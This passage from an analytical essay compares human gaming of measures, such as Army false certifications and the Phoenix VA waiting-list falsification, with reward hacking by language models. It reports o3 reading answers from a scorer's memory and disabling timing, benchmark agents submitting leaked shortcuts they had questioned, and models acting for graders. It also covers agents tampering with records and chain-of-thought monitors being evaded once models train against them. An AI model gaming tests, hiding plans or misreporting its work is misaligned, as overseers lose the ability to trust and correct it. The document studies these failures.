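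Some of the falsehoods had become routine paperwork. Army rules require officers to hold regular counselling meetings with the people they evaluate, and three members of the chain of command confirm on a form that the meetings took place. Wong and Gerras report that the meetings rarely happen and that officers make up the dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

In combat, after a bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement, a captain falsified the distance between the blast and one of them on a brain injury report. The true distance might have led a superior to order an evacuation, and the captain believed his soldiers would die without a leader.

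Most of this is deceptive gaming by the definitions above, because a training certificate exists to make its reader believe that someone did the training. Yet many of the officers did not consider themselves dishonest. Wong and Gerras explain this partly by *ethical fading*, a term from behavioural ethics for when people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. Euphemisms contribute to it, such as calling a false report "prioritising" or "accepting risk". Repetition does too, since an officer may feel uneasy the first time he confirms having read a document he only glanced at, but not the fiftieth. Distance also matters, because an officer who would never lie to his commander's face may be comfortable ticking a box.

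Officers rationalised away any remaining doubts. The most common excuse was that the requirement was stupid, so a false answer restored some sanity. Others said they had lied for the mission or for their soldiers, for example to let them go on leave on time. One captain questioned this excuse, asking how lying for the good of your men ultimately differs from lying for any other reason. Some officers also admitted to career pressure. The Army was shrinking, and a commander who truthfully reported 85% would stand out among colleagues who had all reported 100%.

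Wong and Gerras do not report how many officers admitted to false reporting, or what share of reports were false, so their discussions cannot support their claim that most Army officers routinely lie. They also pressed people for specifics, which may have drawn out the truth or encouraged some to agree with the questioner. The study does establish that false certification was familiar to officers of several ranks in several places, and that a person can know a statement is false without considering it a lie.

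### When the measure replaces the goal

An officer who has printed nine certificates can still say, if pressed, that eight of the soldiers never took the course. Some people who game a measure have lost sight of the gap between the measure and what it stands for. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may gradually come to treat the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this *surrogation* and explained it by attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easy question in place of a hard one. Satisfaction is hard to observe, so the manager relies on the readily available score instead.

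In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several, presumably because having several makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the strategy itself. Surrogation persisted when the incentive was gone and even when maximising the measure cost people money, so it is more than a sensible response to pay. A follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, reports that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less prone to surrogation.

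Surrogation can begin as knowing gaming. Jeremiah Bentley, an accounting researcher, found in 2019 that people paid on a single measure first distorted their decisions to suit it and then changed their beliefs about how much the measure drove the real outcome. He suggests they may have changed their beliefs to reduce the discomfort of acting against them. If so, gaming can become less intentional over time while the behaviour stays the same. A manager who knowingly gamed a survey at first might sincerely deny doing so a few years later.

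Laboratory experiments with pay and invented strategies are quite different from running a hospital. Surrogation also does not always lead to gaming. A manager who mistakes the score for the goal may still raise the score by treating customers well. The danger comes when an easier way to raise it appears, because she would see nothing wrong with using it.

### From the boat to o3

The program that drove the boat in circles around the lagoon was less aware of what it was doing than any manager. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have understood that its play differed from what they intended. The old view that people game proxies knowingly and machines do so by accident is based largely on systems like this one.

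METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, argued in June 2025 that language models no longer fit the pattern. It had given o3 automatically scored programming and research tasks. One task was to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the code accurately.

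After o3 produced one plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its actions had been in line with what the user wanted.

A "no" given afterwards shows that o3 could recognise the distinction when a question pointed to it, but not that it had done so while writing the plan. Similarly, an officer may see a form as a lie only once an interviewer has called it one. METR therefore also stated the distinction in advance, adding various instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 attempts,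 although METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 may not have believed it.

METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them. The comparison still suggests that agents who understand a task well enough to cheat at it can behave differently.

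### What agents wrote about their own shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) provides a larger body of evidence. It tested seven language-model agents on small prediction problems with a shortcut planted in the data. Each agent received a table of training examples and a public test table, and worked to improve a program that predicted a target value. Its instructions were to get the best possible score on the public test. The researchers then scored the finished program on a hidden test with the shortcut removed.

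In one of the three tasks, each row of data belonged to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the target was

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the row's 50 measured features, $\beta$ holds the fixed weights that turn them into a prediction, and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to entity $e$. An honest program can learn $\beta$ but has no way to work out $b_e$ from the features. The same entities appeared in the training table and the public test, though, so an agent could average the known values for each entity and recover the offset as well. The hidden test had only new entities, for which this is useless. A second task contained near-copies of test rows in the training data. In a third the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn and an honest program would be right about half the time.

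Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified each run as reward hacking or not. On average they flagged 57.1% of runs, and they agreed on 681. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read what the agents had written in those 681 runs.

| What the agent's writing showed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
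| Raised only general worries about performance on new data | 225 | 33.0% |
| No sign of awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| No usable writing | 6 | 0.9% |

In 59.3% of the runs, the agent either named the shortcut or questioned its validity, but this figure may include agents that did not know they were gaming the score. In the 42.7% of runs where the agent presented the shortcut as a success, it plainly understood how the shortcut worked. However, the instructions were to get the best public score, so the agent could have misunderstood the purpose of the task and concluded that looking up entities was the job. The other 16.6% are stronger evidence of knowing gaming, because those agents submitted work that they had called into question.

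Some of the hacking, by contrast, was probably unwitting. The judges were told to count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if it produced a program that did well only on the public test. An agent that tries several standard methods and keeps the best scorer could make use of the near-copies without noticing them.

The models also differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned it in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness in almost half of its 34 runs.

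In half of all the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule telling agents not to count a better score as a success if it depended on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities, to discard any experiment they suspected of this, and to report the problem. Agents in these runs had been told what was forbidden, so ignorance can't explain their hacking. The rule reduced the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the fall, with its rate dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%.

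The rule had a larger effect on what agents wrote. The researchers compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which an agent hacked both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share presenting the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, while the share questioning its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The combined share barely changed, from 65.2% to 63.1%. The agents noticed the shortcut about as often as before and were more willing to describe it as a problem, but they still submitted it. Over a quarter of the runs with the rule combined a clear statement of the true goal, an admission that the method might violate it, and the violation. Of the benchmark's results, this one comes closest to knowing gaming.

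In a smaller trial, the researchers had agents label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure as they went, and told them never to keep an invalid one. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 56.3% ended in hacking, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

These findings all depend on language models' judgments of how models behaved. Gemini 3 Flash, which made 675 of these classifications, was also one of the seven agents, and 28 of its classifications contradicted the explanations given with them. The models that judged hacking agreed with human reviewers in 19 of 25 cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

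### Is written reasoning evidence of intent?

What a model writes about its own cheating, or about graders, is weak evidence of what causes its behaviour. METR checked whether o3's private chain of thought matched its final output. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious chains of thought, plus ten chosen at random. The reasoning closely resembled what o3 had written in its final output, but both could be wrong about why it cheated.

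Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) take the objection seriously in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, another account of the belief-changing experiments on o3. They argue that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its actions. In their tests, two unfinished versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

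Researchers can sometimes find unwritten awareness of grading in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation affected what the model did. Training can also teach models to leave such reasoning out of what they write, which makes its absence even harder to interpret.

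Text can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may mention a grader that has no influence on its answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to record separately whether a piece of reasoning refers to the grader, gives the grader as a reason for answering, or suspects a test. Separating these is useful, but the second category still covers only the reason the model states, which may not be why it gave the answer.

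People's stated reasons have the same weakness. An officer who says he falsified a form for his soldiers' sake is explaining himself after the fact, in a way that flatters him, and he may not know how much his own career influenced him. An interviewer also can't be sure whether the denial in the fifth minute or the confession in the twenty-fifth was closer to the truth.

For both human organisations and learned systems, it is better to ask what the agent would have done if it had believed something else. One officer told Wong and Gerras that he took care over figures when a commander would read them, and was less exact when they went to a staff office and would not affect a decision. If he behaved that way, his accuracy depended on who was reading, which is good evidence that he could tell an accurate report from a poor one. But nobody could test this by having him prepare the same report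 again under identical conditions, with only his belief about the reader changed.

Researchers can vary what a model has learned about the preferences of its graders and its developer's leadership, then measure how its behaviour changes. In Højmark and colleagues' promise-keeping test, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and 9% if it had learned the reverse. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86.

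To check the method, the researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the two sets of documents favoured one side, and they tested only programming work. Still, the late version of o3 had learned what both its developer and the grader wanted, and it mostly did what the grader wanted. That fits the definition of knowing gaming, and the evidence doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

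### What intent predicts

A principal who knows how deliberately an agent is gaming a proxy can better predict what the agent will do next. After the principal closes a loophole, an agent that was exploiting it out of habit continues the same behaviour, while one that was exploiting it knowingly stops and may then do the work or look for another loophole.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often assumed that its files contained the answers and wrote code to read them, though they did not. METR counted this as reward hacking because it suspected that training had instilled the habit. Searching where no loophole existed is consistent with habit, but the agent was also looking for answers it should not have used.

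Restating the rule should help most when the agent has misread it. The small effects of doing so in METR's tests and in *BAITBENCH* suggest that misreading explains only a minority of the hacking, with GPT-5.4 a possible exception. They do not show that the models knowingly broke the rule in the other cases, because a fixed habit would also persist after the rule was restated. A reminder would not have helped the Army officers, who knew the rule but had 41 fewer days than they needed to comply with it.

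The grades differ most when nobody is monitoring or measuring. Surrogation persists after the reward is removed, so a manager who mistakes survey scores for customer satisfaction will keep pursuing the scores. An officer who invents counselling dates does so because a form requires them. Without the form he would stop, though he still might not hold the meetings. Someone like Shipman behaves worse once he is no longer under suspicion.

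A model that works for the grader's approval is harder to predict. Without a grader it has nothing to aim at, as Højmark and colleagues point out, and its developer's wishes never guided it. If it sought approval only as a means to something else, it has no reason to keep behaving well once graders no longer have power over it. METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward, and it cheated anyway, either out of habit or because it thought the evaluation counted.

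It is difficult to test how a system behaves when unwatched, because testing it involves watching it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a model had to choose between the grader's preference and the users'. It chose the users' preference and said it did so because graders would reward that choice.

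## What does each kind of gamer hide, and from whom?

*Concealment* covers at least three situations. The first is *opacity*, where nobody can read the process behind a result, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A trained neural network is opaque even when it isn't gaming anything, because its weights are numbers that people can't read as reasons. The second is *omission*, where an act goes unreported. For example, a hospital might cancel follow-up appointments to meet a target for new patients, then file a return that only has to cover new patients. The third is *deception*, where someone or something makes a false record, as when an Army officer invents the date of a counselling meeting.

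A false record doesn't prove that its maker meant to mislead anyone, so deception in this sense is broader than the deceptive gaming defined earlier. A gamer can also hide something from one audience but not another. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted made-up accuracy figures, it misled the program that checked its work, but it set out the plan in reasoning that researchers could read. People do much the same when they hide a practice from headquarters but discuss it freely with colleagues.

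### The Phoenix waiting lists

The Phoenix VA Health Care System, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), treats veterans in Arizona. In 2013 its director, Sharon Helman, made faster access to primary care its "Wildly Important Goal", and managers put up posters showing how each clinic was doing. In her self-assessment for that financial year, she claimed that 50% of new patients had received a primary care appointment within 14 days. She got a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495, but VA later took back both.

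The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) sampled appointments from August 2013, the month Helman's claim was based on. Investigators estimated that about 16% of new patients had received an appointment within 14 days of the earliest sign that they wanted care. The estimate for the whole year was 13%. Both figures leave out people who were still waiting. According to the inspector general's interim report, as quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, VA's national data showed an average wait of 24 days for 226 new-patient appointments, but investigators found an average of 115.

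Omission accounts for much of the gap. VA started a new patient's clock only when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list, so a request that nobody had entered did not worsen the figures. In April 2014, about 1,400 veterans were on the official list. Investigators found more than 3,500 others waiting for an appointment who weren't on it. About 1,800 names were in a computer report of new enrollees who had asked for care, but the scheduling service did not use that report. About 600 more were on printed screenshots from a telephone helpline, and some people were on more than one of these unofficial lists.

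Staff said they kept such printouts in their desks for days or weeks before entering the names. They then destroyed the printouts because of the personal information on them, so investigators couldn't identify the earlier callers or confirm that all of them eventually got an appointment.

For established patients, staff made false records. VA measured these patients' waits from the "desired date". Schedulers were supposed to ask the patient for this date without regard to which appointments were free. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they had based the date on the doctor's availability or the next opening. A scheduler would find a free slot, ask the patient to accept it, back out of the program and enter the slot's date as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero. In the official data, 66% of established patients' primary care appointments had a zero-day wait.

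Some staff also changed dates afterwards. Supervisors told schedulers to review reports of appointments with waits over 14 days. Of the 34 staff who knew about these reports, 11 said they had "fixed" entries or had been told to. Fixing an entry meant rebooking the patient for the same day and time with a later desired date.

Associated Press' *Highlights of the VA investigators’ interim report* (2014) described the records behind the 24-day average as falsified. That description fits the desired dates better than the new patients' waits. The final review attributes most of the discrepancy for new patients to delays before anyone created the appointment, so the average would still be far too low even if schedulers entered every one of those appointments accurately.

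In an email of February 2014, Christopher Burke, the head of primary care at Phoenix, questioned how half of new patients could be getting an appointment within 14 days when more than 1,000 people were on the official list, which was meant for patients who could not get one within 90 days. He had asked the scheduling service whether clerks were holding people on the list until a slot within 14 days came up, and it had told him no. His best guess was that clerks were so far behind that they filled only the nearest slots and left later ones empty. As the clerks began to catch up and got more patients off the list, Phoenix's score on the 14-day measure fell from 50% to 35%.

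A scheduler later told investigators that she had in fact received the instruction Burke asked about, which was not to take a veteran off the list unless she found an appointment within two weeks. Whoever answered Burke may have lied or may not have known about the instruction.

Two other problems looked like tampering but probably weren't. VA's national data showed fewer than 300 people on the Phoenix list when the local system held about 1,400. Technicians traced this to one faulty entry, which had blocked the transmission of 1,046 records for almost a year. One of them thought sabotage unlikely because it would have taken extensive knowledge of the system. Staff also reported that dead patients they had removed from the list kept reappearing on it. VA had left some of the system's audit controls switched off, which limited what investigators could establish about the past and made it hard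 to tell a software fault from a cover-up. Once VA switched them on, seven altered records were traced to an automatic routine that cancelled a death entry if no official date of death was on file.

### Who knew, and how it came out

The practices were not much of a secret inside the hospital. The inspector general found that executives and senior clinical staff knew their subordinates were using improper scheduling methods. In July 2013 a program analyst objected by email to calling the goal a success while veterans waited weeks for anyone to create their appointment, and he asked a colleague to pass his view to Helman. An ethics panel then recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the improved waiting times. Phoenix did not publish the number, on the grounds that clinics were still introducing the list. Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and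 mirrors?" when a doctor at another VA system asked how Phoenix had cut its wait for new patients from 238 days to 7.

Investigators found it much harder to establish who had ordered what. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) describes the criminal inquiry that the office then conducted with the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Thirteen schedulers said they had altered desired dates and that supervisors had told them to. They implicated six supervisors, one of whom had died. The other five denied intentionally giving such instructions.

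Two of the five described a misunderstanding. They thought that if a patient turned down several early openings and accepted a later one, the later date should count as the desired date, since the clinic had not caused the delay. That reading violated VA policy, but it isn't absurd. Two schedulers said another supervisor had told them to change dates, while a third said he had called entering the appointment date as the desired date "cheating" and had taught her the correct method.

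Investigators searched about a million emails and other files, as well as recordings of management meetings, and found no intentional misconduct in them. One former department head had emailed his doctors a procedure for choosing a new desired date whenever the first could not be met within two weeks. He said he would never have sent it to the whole department if he had thought of it as gaming. His argument is somewhat persuasive, but people also write freely about practices they no longer see as wrong. The lack of incriminating emails also doesn't rule out spoken orders. One scheduler said he was instructed by telephone, and a nurse said she was instructed in staff meetings, though schedulers had an obvious reason to say they were following orders.

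People, rather than checks on the data, brought the gaming to public attention. The main complainants were Samuel Foote, a doctor who had retired from the Phoenix system, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of its clinics. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments. The inspector general identified 40 patients who had died while on the official list. In a wider review of 3,409 patients, he found 28 with clinically significant delays related to access or scheduling, six of whom had died. He could not say conclusively that the delays had caused any deaths, but *Delays Didn't Necessarily Cause Veteran Deaths, VA Report Finds* (Good, Marshall and Dooley, 2014) reported this as a stronger finding that they had caused none.

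After the story reached the national press, people made about 445 allegations about other VA facilities. In VA's own audit, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a desired date other than the patient's, and 76% of facilities had at least one such case. The problem clearly extended beyond Phoenix, though the percentages are rough because the audit had little time and no independent verification.

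### Superiors who look away

A subordinate can hide a practice more easily if the people above would rather not find it. Bevan and Hood call the missing audit of the English star-rating data an "audit hole", and suggest that a suspicious reader might see it as a "Nelson's eye" game, in which people at the centre of government avoid looking for evidence that would spoil a reported success. The name refers to the admiral who is said to have raised a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. Bevan and Hood offer this as an interpretation, and the absence of an audit could equally reflect cost or neglect.

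They find stronger complicity in the Soviet economy. All the bodies that supervised an enterprise had an interest in the same success indicators as its director, so they deliberately overlooked gaming or even encouraged it. In the earlier inequality for a manager's decision to game, $q$ was the chance that someone catches her. A supervisor whose own standing depends on the same figure has a reason to keep $q$ low. He can do this by accepting the figures he receives, without ordering anything or taking part in a plot.

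At VA, the information did reach higher levels. A 2010 memorandum from headquarters described many of the scheduling tricks later found in Phoenix. The regional office reported in January 2012 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules, and found much the same when it visited again in May 2013. In the nine years to 2014, the inspector general published 20 reports on waiting times and access to care.

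The response to it failed. Phoenix certified every year from 2010 to 2013 that its schedulers checked the new-enrollee report daily, though several of its officials later said they hadn't known the report existed. One regional executive admitted that he had known Phoenix was never fully compliant and had not questioned its certificates. He blamed unclear instructions. In May 2013 headquarters waived the annual certificate, which hospital directors had resisted signing for fear that inspectors might later find their statements inaccurate. The directors filled in a checklist instead, and 114 of the 127 facilities other than Phoenix reported that they were identifying and avoiding improper scheduling.

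The Soviet explanation only partly fits this case. The regional director's appraisal, like Helman's, included waiting-time measures, so both had an interest in the same numbers. But these measures made up about a tenth of Helman's overall rating, and the VA Office of Inspector General found a similar weight in the appraisals of other senior staff. The regional director also maintained that she had always told hospitals she cared about access, not numbers. Embarrassment, overwork and the wish to avoid a quarrel may explain as much as pay does.

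### Concealment without fear

Several schedulers at Phoenix said they had hidden things because they feared a reprimand. A learned system can learn to hide its gaming without anything like that fear if its developer uses a detector to penalise cheating during training.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and has a second model read its chain of thought for signs of cheating. An attempt earns 1 if the program passes its tests, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if the detector raises an alarm. If $q$ is now the chance that the detector catches an exploit, an exploit that always passes the tests has an expected reward of

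$$1 - \lambda q.$$

In an invented example, a pass earns 1 and being caught by the detector subtracts 1. Honest work passes 20% of the time and never triggers the detector, so it is worth 0.2 on average. Exploits always pass, but the detector catches 90% of them when the model has written out its plan and 10% when it hasn't. An exploit with a written plan is then worth 0.1, less than honest work, while one without is worth 0.9, so training makes the first rarer and the second more common. Before the developer added the detector, both kinds of exploit were worth 1, so the reward favoured neither over the other.

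The arithmetic holds even if the model doesn't know that a detector exists, as long as some attempts happen to escape detection. If such attempts are rare at first, the penalty may mostly strengthen honest work for a while. With longer training, they have more chances to appear and become common. Wang and colleagues describe a general tendency of this kind, in which a model and its evaluator adapt to each other during training and often settle on the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

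In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a reasoning model comparable to o3-mini as it trained on programming tasks. The model had learned two widely usable tricks for making faulty code appear to pass its tests. At that stage of training, it often stated its plans openly in its chain of thought. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cases when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final output.

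The researchers then added a training penalty for attempts in which the monitor found an intention to cheat in the model's reasoning. A modest amount of this training made models more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning. It cheated somewhat less than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means tolerating some cheating they could otherwise have suppressed.

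The experiment tested one laboratory's model on one kind of task, so we can't tell from it how much pressure other models would need before the same thing happened. It does show that a monitor can detect cheating well until someone trains a model against it. A developer who watched only the number of alarms would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

The result also does not show that the model meant to deceive. Replacing a plan in the chain of thought with an innocent explanation comes closer to creating a false record than simply omitting the plan, but selection could produce either in a system with no idea that anyone was reading. Recent models may also hide their plans deliberately. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it had learned about graders, and a model that can do that might also change what it writes once it learns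 that someone penalises certain reasoning.

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the graders in its training do not see the chain of thought, which removes the direct pressure that Baker and colleagues studied. In the same month it also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that it tells a reader less about what the model is doing. Both can be true because graders still score the model's answers and actions, and the same weights produce the reasoning, so training on the answers and actions can alter the reasoning too. A model may also need to write less as it becomes more capable. The decline in monitorability doesn't by itself indicate that Astra omits or falsifies anything, but if Astra did, people reading its reasoning would now be less likely to notice.

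### What hiding costs

Concealment among people is hard to maintain because those who take part must trust one another, keep quiet and remember what they have told to whom. At Phoenix, the analyst complained in writing. One scheduler stopped changing dates and received only a verbal warning. Another gave investigators about 200 old printouts that a co-worker had found in a drawer. When investigators interviewed schedulers in May and June 2014, many described the practice and said who had told them to do it.

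Leaks can still take years, as they did at three of the nine English trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. Four of the nine found the problem themselves, and the other five cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders. These nine are only the cases that came to light, so they probably overstate how often concealment fails.

A model trained into a habit of leaving plans out of its reasoning has none of these difficulties. It needs no accomplice and has no colleague who might report it. It doesn't have to work at keeping its story consistent between runs, because the same weights produce the habit each time. Asking the model may not help either, since it may be unable to describe its own habit accurately.

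The developer, however, has kinds of evidence that the Phoenix investigators lacked. They could not recover the shredded printouts or rerun 2013 with a different target. A developer can log every action, repeat a task hundreds of times with one detail changed, and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents a grader. The developer also has the model's weights, though they remain hard to interpret. Logs are useful only if someone reads them and the agent can't alter them, and agents in the July 2026 incident did tamper with records.

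A discovery about one copy of a model also applies more widely than a discovery about one part of an organisation. Investigators could infer little about other hospitals from what they learned about Phoenix, and they had to open inquiries at 93 sites. Copies of a model with the same weights have the same trained habits, so a developer who finds a habit in one copy has good reason to expect it in all of them.

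## How hard and how fast does each push on the measure?

The strength of optimisation pressure is how far it moves behaviour towards the highest score the proxy allows, and its speed is how soon behaviour gets there. English ambulance services responded quickly once ministers attached penalties to the eight-minute target, but most went little further than the required 75%. The program that played CoastRunners began by steering almost at random and ended up collecting points in a lagoon for whole games.

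### Effort that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output and staff would respond strongly to a bonus. They answer that most jobs contain several tasks, so rewarding one draws attention away from the others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to drill the basics covered by the tests. The critics thought a fixed wage would be better.

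An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Let $a$ be a teacher's effort on tested skills and $u$ her effort on everything else. Her effort costs her

$$C = \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{au}{2}.$$

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The final term makes work on one task more tiring the more she already does of the other. She cares about both kinds of teaching, which gives her a satisfaction of 1 per unit of each, and the school adds a bonus $b$ per unit of $a$. She therefore maximises $(1+b)a + u - C$. At her best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so $1 + b = a + u/2$ and $1 = u + a/2$. Solving these gives

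$$a = \frac{0.5 + b}{0.75}, \qquad u = \frac{0.5 - 0.5b}{0.75}.$$

Suppose the result is worth $a \times u$ to the school, because neither kind of teaching is much use without the other.

| Bonus $b$ | Tested effort $a$ | Untested effort $u$ | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring what the bonus costs, the school does best with a bonus of 0.25. The teacher works more in total and loses only some of the balance between her tasks. At 0.5, the school does no better than it would with no bonus. At 1, she works even harder, but the school gets nothing of value. Her effort on the tested skills rises with each increase in the bonus.

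The best bonus gets smaller as the tasks compete more. If the coefficient on $au$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so that work on one task comes almost entirely at the expense of the other, the best bonus falls below 0.01, and a bonus of 0.11 is enough to end the untested teaching. This is close to the case Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study, where the cost depends only on total effort. They prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract in that case, even if one task is easy to measure.

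In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where powerful bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

The model covers strength but not speed, because its agent chooses her efforts only once. A teacher who understands the new bonus could change her lessons the week the school announces it.

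### From one run in a thousand to nearly all

Training usually takes many steps to make the same kind of move. In the earlier invented example of a cheating detector, an exploit without a written plan earned an average reward of 0.9, and honest work earned 0.2. Suppose the policy starts out using that exploit in 0.1% of runs and works honestly in the rest. Each update multiplies the probability of each strategy by $e^{\text{reward}}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Since $e^{0.9}/e^{0.2}$ is about 2, the odds of exploiting roughly double with every update. The last column of the table assumes that honest work really solves the task 20% of the time and the exploit never does.

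| Updates | Runs with the exploit | Average reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.22 | 19% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.57 | 10% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.88 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Very little seems to happen during the first five updates, and then the policy comes to use the exploit almost all the time. A developer who checked it only every 20 updates would see it go from almost no cheating to almost constant cheating between one check and the next.

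Making the exploit rarer at the outset delays its spread only slightly. If it starts at one run in a million instead of one in a thousand, it passes half of all runs after 20 updates instead of 10. But some run has to discover it first, and how long that takes depends on how many attempts the developer samples. If the exploit occurs in one run in a thousand, it would take 125 updates on average to appear once with eight attempts per update, whereas with 10,000 attempts it would appear about ten times in the first update. Agents that search deliberately can be quicker still. In the July 2026 incident, they took about four hours to discover a general cheat.

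The number of updates in the table also depends on the step size. If each update used a factor of $e^{0.1 \times \text{reward}}$, the exploit would need 99 updates to pass 50% and 165 to pass 99%. Honest work normally improves during training, which narrows the gap in reward and slows the exploit's spread.

The exponential form is not just a convenience. A common method of training on human preferences adds a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this to analyse a faulty reward, which it splits into two parts:

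$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s.$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, $s$ is a spurious feature that raters rewarded, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on real quality. Because $s$ is also in the exponent, training amplifies it along with quality. The paper gives a small example in which this lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well during training.

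### Scores that rise and then fall

In both invented examples, pushing harder on the proxy eventually harms the true goal. Whether this happens in real training is hard to measure, because someone has to keep observing the true goal, and human raters are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

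They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To record how far behaviour had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities of answers differ from the original ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

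$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the formula puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the return to the starting score at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

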